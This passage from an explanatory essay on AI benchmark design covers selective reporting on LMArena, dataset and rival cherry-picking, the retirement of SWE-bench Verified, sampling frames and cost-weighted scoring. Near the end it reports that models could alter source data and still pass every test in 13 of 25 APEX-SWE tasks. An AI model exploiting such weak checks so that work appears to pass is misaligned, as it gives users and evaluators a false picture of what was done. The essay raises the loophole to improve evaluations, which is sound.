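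LMArena also objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The table above shows how much the assumed variation matters. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a typical spread of 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires 27. LMArena's estimate of 11 points from 50 versions requires a spread of only 5.

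Part of the disagreement is over what to count. LMArena estimated only the effect of luck, and argued that any large gain must come from a better model, which a benchmark should help developers find. This is a good defence on the question of luck, but the model chosen this way is the one Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best one for a hospital or a law firm.

Singh and colleagues had evidence that training on Arena data can improve a model's results on Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge. They trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. Against a fixed opponent, the copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons, and the copy trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the first copy scored 66.5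 and the second 65.9. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, but Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

Developers also had very unequal access to such data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received less than a third. They also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though only 47 were officially listed as retired. Visitors' questions change over time, so a retired model's frozen score may no longer be comparable with a new one. LMArena answered that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies tested more because they built more. Several of the critics had a disclosed conflict of interest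 because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

The platform has since changed some of its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the model's score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in (LMArena, 2025). In September 2025, the platform introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model tested anonymously before release (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It now keeps a public list of retired models. A developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

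Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in autumn 2026, still lets developers test several versions of a model, receive the results privately and leave the weaker ones unpublished. It sets no limit on the number of versions. Fresh votes remove the luck from a winner's score, but readers still can't see how many versions lost. In 2025 Arena promised to share all the votes behind its public ranking, but by April 2026 its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) offered only "a fraction of the data".

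### Choosing the benchmarks

A developer with a single version can still choose which tests to report. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and checked whether each method would look best on some small selection of them. There are hundreds of ways to choose four datasets from 13, and studies in the field often report results on about four.

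| Datasets reported | Methods that could look best | Methods that could look among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

With the right choice of three datasets, 12 of the 13 forecasting methods could each rank in the top three. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but a selection of as many as six datasets could still show it as the winner. Reporting six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40 per cent, but 77 per cent of methods could still reach the top three. These percentages don't carry over to language models, but a developer choosing among dozens of public benchmarks has at least as much freedom to select favourable results.

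Researchers ran similar experiments before today's chatbots existed. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard methods on 66 datasets and found that selecting just five of the datasets could reverse the methods' true ranking. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) presented a deliberately worthless method that beat the usual one on all 20 datasets its inventors chose to report. It also pointed out that outsiders have essentially no way to know whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

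Companies can avoid comparison with competitors altogether by using their own benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal coding test, against 68.5 for its predecessor. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the test's contents. Models are less likely to have seen the answers to a private test in training, which is a real advantage, but readers have to trust the company about everything else.

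### Choosing the rivals and the metric

A developer can make its new model appear to lead by leaving a competitor's newest model out of the comparison. Suppose the developer's model scores 70, the competitor's old model scores 62 and the competitor's new model scores 74. A launch table that includes only the competitor's old model will show the developer eight points ahead, when it is actually four points behind the new one. Giving the models different harnesses can distort the table further.

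Such gaps also arise without any intent to deceive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models on 233 agent tasks in *OmniStepBench*. Their table includes OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but the strongest Google model in it is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon joined Arena's coding ranking on the same day as GPT-6.1 Sol, 30 September 2026, according to Arena's changelog, which also shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro had been on Arena since February. Anyone who used the table to compare the two companies would be comparing an old Google model with a new OpenAI one. Cost or a deadline may explain the omission, and Liu and colleagues list every model, so a careful reader can notice that one is missing. Some of them work at Xiaomi, which makes several of the models in the table.

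Developers can also choose between scoring rules. Arena has a setting called style control, which tries to separate the content of an answer from its length and formatting. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth with this setting on. The ranking without style control is a better guide to which answers people prefer as they stand, while the adjusted ranking is a better guide to their substance. A developer who sees both rankings before deciding which one matters will naturally find reasons to choose the more favorable one.

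Honest evaluators also change metrics after seeing results, sometimes with good reason. Arena used to score "steerability" by whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that got everything right the first time earned no credit, so in September 2026 Arena changed the rule to count every turn it could judge. The new rule is more sensible, but Arena already knew it would help the newest leading models, which need fewer corrections. Arena handled this properly: it announced the change, explained it and promised to recalculate the scores.

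### Removing the tasks that models solve

Benchmark makers often select in the other direction, by removing easy tasks. Liu and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.5-27B three times on each candidate single-step task and dropped the tasks it solved every time. Where a source benchmark labelled tasks by difficulty, they kept only the medium and hard ones.

Removing tasks that strong models all solve makes it easier to tell those models apart. Suppose two models solve 980 and 990 out of 1,000 ordinary tasks. If the benchmark maker removes 900 tasks that both models solve, they will score 80 and 90 per cent on the remaining 100. The gap is still ten tasks, but it has grown from one percentage point to ten, and the test costs a tenth as much to run.

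After filtering, however, the score no longer measures the success rate on ordinary work. Someone who reads 80 per cent as "fails one job in five" overestimates the failure rate by a factor of ten, because that model fails one ordinary job in 50. Critics can misuse a filtered benchmark in this way as easily as advocates can misuse an easy one.

Filtering can also penalise the model used to do it, as with the adversarial tests that Bowman criticised. Suppose that model F always solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, solves 200 half the time, and never solves the other 200, for an average of 70 per cent. The three-out-of-three rule removes the 600 and, by luck, about 25 of the uncertain ones, and F scores only 23 per cent on the 375 left. Model G also averages 70 per cent, but it solves 510 of the 600 and 190 of the other 400, so it will score about 48 per cent on the filtered test.

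Liu and colleagues' results show no clear penalty of this kind. On single-step text tasks, the filter model scored 85.8 per cent, slightly above its successor, Qwen3.6-27B. On single-step tasks with images, it scored 55 per cent, below the 62.5 per cent of a smaller model from its own family, but that group appears to contain only about 20 tasks, so chance could explain the difference. A benchmark maker can let readers check for such a penalty by naming the filter model, as Liu and colleagues did, and by stating how many tasks it removed.

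### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how long a widely published score can mislead when few people examine the tasks. It measures whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, using the software's own tests to check each fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Its scores became standard in launch announcements, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

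OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty grading. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI audited only tasks that models tended to fail, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best model had already scored 80.9.

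The other reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone.

OpenAI wasn't a neutral judge. As The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* observed, contamination can inflate the scores of competing models, especially open-source ones, so a company may gain by retiring a contaminated benchmark. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can check the examples it gave.

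OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

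Ganhotra draws a general rule from these reversals, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people checked the tasks, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how they dealt with contamination. They would give a second score for any part of the benchmark that was cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal tests too. OpenAI's audits fall short of it because the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task.

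With the proposal in place, readers would have learned about the problems with SWE-bench Verified much sooner, but the proposal conflicts with the need to keep test material out of training data. Publishers can reduce this conflict by releasing a label and a short reason for each task without the solution, or by showing the full material only to an outside auditor.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against choosing after the fact is to fix the tasks, settings and metric in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. AI evaluators fix some of these choices in advance. Liu and colleagues set the weights in their mixed scoring rules when they built each task, and Arena commits to publishing a public model's score once testing has begun. Advance plans are quick to write, but they can lock in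 mistakes, such as Arena's old steerability rule. An evaluator who finds a mistake can report both the planned and corrected results. Registration is also weaker when the tasks are public, because a developer can run them privately before registering a plan.

Reporting every run directly addresses best-of-many selection. Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently publish the score of every version, and suggest limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Publishing every score would expose unfinished models, and some developers might stop testing in public. A milder rule would require developers to state how many versions they tried and to publish only the best version's score from a fresh test. The 2,000 new votes in LMArena's 2025 policy give a rough idea of how many votes a fresh test might need.

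Independent testers remove the developer's control over which results appear. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests all the models on its public dashboard with the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But independent testers can still use a flawed benchmark. CAIS had adopted SWE-Bench Pro as a clearer signal before OpenAI found the broken tasks. Checking tasks properly takes a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, which took 1,430 reviews, not counting the work of settling disagreements.

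People who disagree can also design a test together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand on the tasks, the conditions and which results would count against each side. If the two sides in the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" had done this, they would have had to decide before the experiment whether a model could answer with a program. Arena and its critics could enter ten identical copies of one model and ten different versions of another, then publish all 20 scores. That would show how much of the gain from private testing is luck. It would also take a lot of volunteers' time, which is why Singh and colleagues entered only two copies in their own experiment.

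## Deciding which uses the test should represent

A developer could publish every run, fix its metric in advance and still produce a score of little use to most users because it drew the tasks from the wrong source. Statisticians call the source of a sample the sampling frame. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled millions of people, many of them found through telephone directories and car registrations, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. He won 46 of the 48 states. The lists left out many poorer voters, who mostly favoured Roosevelt, and posting ballots to more people on the same lists wouldn't have helped.

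Nobody has a list of everything people do with a general-purpose model, so evaluators use narrower lists, many of which were made for other purposes. Five kinds of list are worth comparing.

| Frame | What goes in | What it leaves out | Whose question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, chosen or weighted by employment or output | Typical work in paid jobs | Private uses, new kinds of work, much of what happens between tasks | A government or economist asking how much paid work models can do |
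| Tasks sold in a market | Jobs that clients advertise, with prices | Work that firms keep for their own staff | A client choosing between a freelancer and a model |
| Usage logs | What people ask models for now | People who don't use the model, and requests that users have given up making | A developer asking whether a new version serves its existing users |
| Fields where the strongest models are worth their price | Difficult, valuable work | Everything that a cheaper model does well enough | An investor following the leading models, or a buyer considering the dearest one |
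| One organisation's own work | Its past jobs | Everyone else's work | That organisation |

### What existing benchmarks cover

Many benchmark makers have used tasks that were easy to specify and check. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures the result by comparing 43 benchmarks for agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, against the US labour market. The researchers built two lists from O*NET, a US government database of the work people do in 1,016 occupations. One sorts work by field, from 23 job families down to specific tasks such as preparing adjusting entries in a company's accounts. The other ignores occupations and sorts work into 41 activities, such as getting information.

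Wang and colleagues placed each benchmark task on these lists by giving GPT-5 the task's instructions and the list, and asking for every entry that applied, so one task could count in several fields. They sampled the large benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added little, which left 10,288 tasks to map. They then compared the number of examples in each field with the number of people who work in it and with their total pay. Another model labelled the tasks in each occupation as digital or physical.

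The examples were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Several other fields where people work mainly on computers hardly appeared.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Coverage of activities was just as uneven. The benchmarks concentrated on getting information (3.1 per cent of employment) and working with computers (2.4 per cent), and included little on dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5 per cent of the fields, or 13 of the 23 job families.

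Such an imbalance can change how a model is judged. Suppose a model succeeds at 85 per cent of computing tasks and 40 per cent of everything else. It would score 67 per cent on a test where 60 per cent of the tasks are computing tasks. If the test weighted computing by its share of US employment, the model would score 43 per cent.

Legal occupations, however, make up less than 1 per cent of US jobs, so a test that mirrored employment would still contain few legal tasks. There is a stronger case for giving more attention to management, which accounts for about 7 per cent of jobs. A high digital share shows that a field is suitable for testing, but not how much weight it should get.

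The mapping also depends on a language model's judgement. Wang and colleagues checked it by hand, but their main text and appendix describe the check differently. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 examples and agreed with the model about 90 per cent of the time. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with it on 92 per cent of fields and 93 per cent of activities. Some disagreements had no clear answer. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because of how someone would do it.

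An error rate near 10 per cent matters most for the smallest categories. Legal work had about 58 of the 19,179 mapped examples. If 1 per cent of the other examples were also legal work and the model had misclassified them, the true number would be about 250, or roughly four times as many. That would still be only 1.3 per cent of the total, so the broad finding that legal work is rare would hold, though the exact figure might be wrong.

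The count has other limits. Only nine tasks were available from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, so its coverage looks narrower than it is. Wang and colleagues also left out tests that need only a single step, and they acknowledge that these cover small pieces of work in many of the missing fields. The number of tasks is also a rough guide to a benchmark's influence. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had few tasks but was very widely quoted.

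Wang and colleagues partly accept a reasonable defence of including so much programming, which is that software is used to do other work. A model that codes well can also help an accountant clean up a spreadsheet, but a coding test won't show whether the model knows which figures the accountant should exclude.

### Starting from occupations

To build OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected occupations using economic data. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, including manufacturing, government and real estate. Within each sector, they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of its work, according to GPT-4o's labels and O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task was. The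 final list has 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed and revised the tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

GDP therefore helps decide which occupations are in the test, but not how much each one counts. An occupation whose workers earn a total of $200 billion a year would have the same number of tasks as one whose workers earn $20 billion, so a plain average gives them equal weight. Anyone who wants to know what share of wages goes to work that models can do has to reweight the results.

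Five tasks also can't represent a whole occupation. The published set involves only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (14 per cent), but 26 of the 41 broad work activities. Experts rated the tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that people with the same job title can have quite different jobs. The director of a summer camp may spend much of the day on activities and equipment, while a recreation worker at a city community centre schedules rooms and fills in forms.

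GDPval also leaves out work that requires a conversation, personal data or a company's own software. It omits much of what happens between tasks, such as winning a client's trust.

Adding occupations to a test can also change the kind of tasks it contains. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks that bring in 36 occupations missing from GDPval, such as purchasing managers and environmental scientists. By its estimates, the median new task takes an expert 4.0 hours and comes with six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval's. If a model scored lower on the enlarged set, the cause could be the new occupations or the longer tasks. The new set also isn't weighted by GDP.

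*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same government data but doesn't rank occupations by economic size. The researchers had a language model screen all 1,016 O*NET entries for work that someone can do on a computer and that produces a checkable result. They grouped the remaining 117 occupations into 51 subfields by the kind of work involved, then added four subfields for newer kinds of work that the official categories lack. Professionals supplied projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, and the pool grew to 1,490 tasks.

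Each project had to match real practice, take an expert substantial time and produce something an evaluator could check objectively. The last requirement narrows the test considerably. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing definite to check. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since software can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. But a game studio is more likely to want a new game than a copy. So a test that covers many subfields can still favour checkable tasks within each one, which is the preference Wang and colleagues criticised.

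The list also affects how broad a benchmark appears. Sun and colleagues count GDPval as covering 16 of their 55 subfields, or 29 per cent, and the Remote Labor Index as covering 14. GDPval covers 48 per cent of the fields on Wang and colleagues' list, and no other benchmark in their study covers more. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 of its own subfields because it was built to fit them. The part of its public set designed for breadth has only one task for each subfield.

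### The case for testing only the most valuable fields

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, thinks both projects were wrong to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) base this criticism on their prediction that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors that can use the strongest models very profitably.

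Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). It deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. In a later post, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that Claude Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

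The economics behind this are sound. Paying for a stronger model makes sense when

value of a success × increase in success rate > extra cost per task

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per task and a strong one costs $10. When writing a property listing worth $20, the cheap model succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the strong one 97 per cent. The improvement is worth 40 cents on average but costs an extra $9. On a chip-design task worth $5,000, the success rates are 5 and 19 per cent, so the same $9 buys an improvement worth $700. A test made of property listings would barely separate the two models, even though the difference between them matters a lot to the chip-design buyer.

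GDPx leaves room for leading models to differ. The best model scored 12 per cent when the benchmark was released at the start of November 2026. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 per cent, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 16.4 per cent.

A government, by contrast, may want to know how soon models could do the work of clerks and estate agents. It then needs a test that includes their sectors, however well a narrower test ranks the leading models. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to measure the economic relevance of AI before widespread adoption, so dropping the sectors that have yet to adopt it would defeat their purpose. Prices also fall, so work that can't justify an expensive model this year may justify an equally good and much cheaper one next year. Only a broad test would show that models were ready for that work.

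Much of the dispute disappears once each side states its purpose. Kan and colleagues offer their advice for tracking the progress of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Their frame is better for that goal than a representative sample of office work, if they have picked the right fields. GDPval is better for estimating how much existing digital work models can do, and Agents' Last Exam is better for finding the kinds of work they fail at.

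Readers may draw broader conclusions from all of these projects than the tests support. The website for SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* presents the benchmark as a measure of "general agentic capability", although SemiAnalysis chose its eleven fields precisely because they differ from the rest of the economy. Sun and colleagues hope that progress on their exam will signal an effect on GDP, but they didn't weight it by economic size, so a pass rate of 24 per cent does not correspond to 24 per cent of GDP.

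### Tasks with a price

Drawing tasks from a market is a less subjective way to decide which work is valuable, because clients have paid for each task. The Remote Labor Index takes projects from the freelance site Upwork, and another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, uses freelance software jobs.

Prices can serve as weights. Suppose a model completes ten jobs worth $50 each and fails at one worth $5,000. It has completed 91 per cent of the jobs but earned 9 per cent of the money. A client with many small jobs would care about the first figure, and an economist estimating lost freelance income would care about the second.

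However, clients usually advertise work they can describe in a brief and hand to a stranger. A firm is unlikely to advertise for someone to calm an angry customer it has served for ten years, or to decide which product to cancel. Prices also reflect wages and bargaining power, so they can be a poor guide to how much a task matters. For example, translating safety instructions may cost less than designing a logo. The market frame suits a client choosing between a freelancer and a model for work that freelancers already do.

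### Usage logs

Developers have a more direct record of what people want from a model in their logs, which contain requests in users' own words. These include half-explained requests, hobbies and private worries that no list of occupations covers. OpenAI's researchers reported that by mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to paid work, and only about 4 per cent concerned programming.

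Other products have different users. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) reviews studies in which Claude conversations clustered in software development and writing, while Microsoft's Copilot was used mostly for information work. An evaluator who weighted uses by ChatGPT's logs could easily rank models differently from one who used Claude's, and neither set of logs would represent people in general.

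Logs are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues explain that people may spread one task over several conversations or do several tasks in one. A casual experiment can also look the same as a request from someone who depends on the answer.

A deeper problem with logs is that they record what models already do well enough for the people who already use them. Suppose the staff of an office have 500 spreadsheet jobs and 500 scheduling jobs a month that they would like to give to a model. The model succeeds at 90 per cent of the spreadsheet jobs and 20 per cent of the scheduling jobs. After a while, people stop asking for what usually fails, and the monthly log settles at 450 spreadsheet requests and 100 scheduling requests.

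| | Weights from the log | Weights from what staff want |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Scheduling | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Present model's score | 77 | 55 |
| Score if scheduling success rose to 80% | 88 | 85 |

Weighting tasks by the log makes the present model look much better for this office than it is, and understates the value of improving its scheduling. Raising success at scheduling from 20 to 80 per cent would add 30 points to the overall score if tasks were weighted by the staff's priorities, but only 11 if they were weighted by the log. A developer guided by the log might well work on spreadsheets instead.

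Research that Lee and colleagues cite is consistent with such a large gap. Massenkoff and McCrory found that people use language models for far less of an occupation's work than estimates of the models' capabilities would predict. People may not have discovered what the models can do, or the estimates may be too generous. We can't tell which from the logs, because they contain only the requests people made.

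Lee and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of reliance in about 888,000 "skill" files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for an agent to do a particular kind of work. Writing one takes more commitment than typing a question, so it is a better sign that someone means to delegate the work. But most contributors are technically skilled early adopters, so this source has a similar bias. The files also matched the work of the highest-paid and most-educated occupations less well. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals may not want to delegate it yet.

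Asking people what they would like to delegate is one way to avoid this circularity, because they can want help with something that no model does well. *JobBench* (2026) does this for 35 occupations in which workers are keen to delegate and AI could have a large economic effect. Its 130 tasks come from work that experts most want an agent to handle. These preferences have their own bias, since people may be keener to give up dull work than valuable work, and their employers may have other priorities.

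Usage logs remain the right source of test tasks for a developer deciding whether to replace one version of a model with another. Existing customers will notice if the new version is worse at what they do every day, even if it is much better at work they never ask for.

### One organisation's own work

A company choosing a model for its own use can avoid many of these problems by testing candidates on work the company has already done. For the law firm in the first section, the 3,200 contracts are a nearly perfect sampling frame for last year's drafting. They are also private, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

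But a firm's archive has gaps too. It usually holds finished documents but not the phone calls in which a client explained what the contract was for. It also leaves out work the firm turned down because a lawyer's time cost too much, although a cheap model might make that work worth doing. A firm that expects AI to change its business should add some such tasks and report them separately, because it has no past results to compare them with.

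This frame is also useless to almost everyone else. A small firm with too few past jobs for a good test may do better by combining its own tasks with a public benchmark in its field and giving its own results more weight as they accumulate.

### The same task in a different setting

An evaluator can choose the right subject and still test the wrong use. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools and role change. Assessing a grant application from prepared documents is much easier than having to find those documents in an archive first, because somebody has already decided what is relevant. Drafting the assessment for a manager is also different from making the manager's decision.

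A model can do worse when prompts leave out information. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the context. Experts had judged 89 per cent of the original prompts to be as clear as they would expect at work, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to find out what the task is.

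The user's expertise matters for a similar reason. An accountant who asks about a tax deduction will probably supply the relevant facts and notice a wrong answer. A shopkeeper with the same question may leave out the one fact that decides the answer, and can't easily check the reply. Experienced professionals wrote GDPval's tasks, so its results mainly show how well models handle requests from people who could have done the work themselves. A test meant to represent use by the public needs requests from the public, including some based on a misunderstanding.

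Language is easy to overlook because so many tests are in English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, as primarily an English text test, and the company measures performance in other languages separately. Someone who uses the main ranking to choose a model for customers in Indonesia is assuming that the models rank in the same order in Indonesian. Lee and colleagues dropped about 12 per cent of the skill files at one stage of their analysis because the descriptions weren't in English. Translating the tasks would only partly solve the problem, because O*NET describes American jobs and a French payroll clerk also works under different laws.

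Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers record the activity a task represents, the setting, what the work must produce and which parts of it the score covers. Recording the last item can reveal what the score misses. They examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a model could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, the model had to upload a list of users to a storage service. The tests checked that a non-empty file had arrived in the right place, but not that it contained the right users.

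### Weighting by the cost of an error

Weighting uses by frequency is a natural starting point, but it treats all failures as equally bad. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, counting as a failure any task on which graders had preferred the human's work. The experts most often judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3 per cent of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

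Even at a rate that low, catastrophic failures can cost more than hiring a professional to do the work. Suppose a model fails in this sense on 60 of every 100 tasks, and 3 per cent of those failures, or 1.8, are catastrophic. If each catastrophic failure does $50,000 of damage and nobody catches it in time, the average cost is $900 per task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional would charge an average of $361 per task. They note that their savings calculations don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

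A rare use should get more weight than its share of requests when its errors cost much more than ordinary errors. For example, a clinic might send a model 1,000 requests a month, 990 about letters and appointments and ten about drug doses. An error in a letter costs $5 to fix, while an error in a dose costs $5,000 on average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on letters and appointments | 99% | 95% |
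| Success on doses | 80% | 98% |
| Success weighted by frequency | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Expected cost of errors per month | $10,050 | $1,250 |

Model A is clearly better if the clinic weights each use by its frequency. But model A makes two dose errors a month, while model B makes one every five months, so the clinic should choose B. If the clinic multiplies each use's frequency by the harm an error in it would cause, doses get 91 per cent of the weight even though they are 1 per cent of the requests.

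The clinic can choose between the models without knowing exactly what a dose error costs, because Model B is better whenever that cost is above $110. People who put it at $2,000 and people who put it at $20,000 can therefore agree on the model. Calculating this break-even point also guards against abuse. Anyone can make a remote danger outweigh everything else by assigning it an enormous cost, but the break-even figure shows how large that cost would have to be to change the decision.

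Supervision can change which model is better. If a pharmacist reviews every dose and catches 99 per cent of the errors, the average cost of an error falls to $50, plus the pharmacist's time. Model A then becomes the better choice, provided the pharmacist stays alert when the model is nearly always right. Extra weight makes the most sense for uses where nobody is likely to catch a mistake before it does harm, or where the harm is hard to undo.

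It also matters who is harmed by an error. A clinic that considered only the harm to itself might give doses too little weight, since the patient suffers most of the harm. A regulator judging the same model should include the harm to the patient, and may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Giving a rare use more weight in the final score doesn't provide more evidence about it. If the clinic tested 200 requests, chosen in proportion to how often each kind occurs, about two would concern doses, and those two answers would determine 91 per cent of the score.

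## Drawing the tasks and deciding how many are needed

The clinic that drew 200 requests and got only two about doses could have drawn 100 requests of each kind, then applied its weights to the two success rates. In this method, called stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the frame into groups before testing, draws tasks at random within each group, checks them, and multiplies each group's success rate by its weight. The number of tasks drawn from a group then affects how precisely the evaluator can estimate its success rate, but not its weight in the overall result.

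### From a frame to an estimate

Grouping tasks is most useful when the model's success rate differs between groups, or when the user wants a separate result for each. Grouping by type of document or customer often works well, but grouping by difficulty may work badly if the difficulty labels come from the people who wrote the questions. NIST used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and found that its estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' labels.

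The evaluator should use a random number generator to choose the tasks within each group, because a person asked to pick typical tasks may prefer tidy ones that are easy to mark. Someone then has to read the chosen tasks. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and this is usually possible with a few hundred tasks. If a task refers to a missing file, the evaluator should replace it with another random draw from the same group. The evaluator should finish this check before seeing any model's results, because the results could otherwise influence which tasks are replaced.

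Suppose a firm divides its work into three groups and draws 100 tasks from each.

| Group | Weight | Success rate | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.5 | 80% | 40 |
| Letters | 0.3 | 60% | 18 |
| Tax advice | 0.2 | 40% | 8 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 66 |

The standard error combines the uncertainty in the three groups:

√(0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.3² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.2² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.027

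The standard error is 2.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the firm can be fairly confident that the true figure is between 61 and 71 per cent.

Suppose the firm instead takes the 300 tasks that are easiest to collect, and 90 per cent of them are contracts, with 5 per cent from each of the other groups. The model would score about 77 per cent, which is 11 points too high. The standard error would be 2.4 points, slightly smaller than before, so the firm could not tell from these figures that the score was wrong. If it collected 30,000 tasks in the same way, the standard error would fall to 0.24 points, and the firm would be almost certain of a score that was still about 11 points too high.

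The firm could partly correct for this by applying the proper weights to the tasks it has. But with only 15 tasks in each of the smaller groups, the standard error would rise to 4.7 points. Reweighting also can't help if the easily collected tax questions are unlike the firm's other tax questions.

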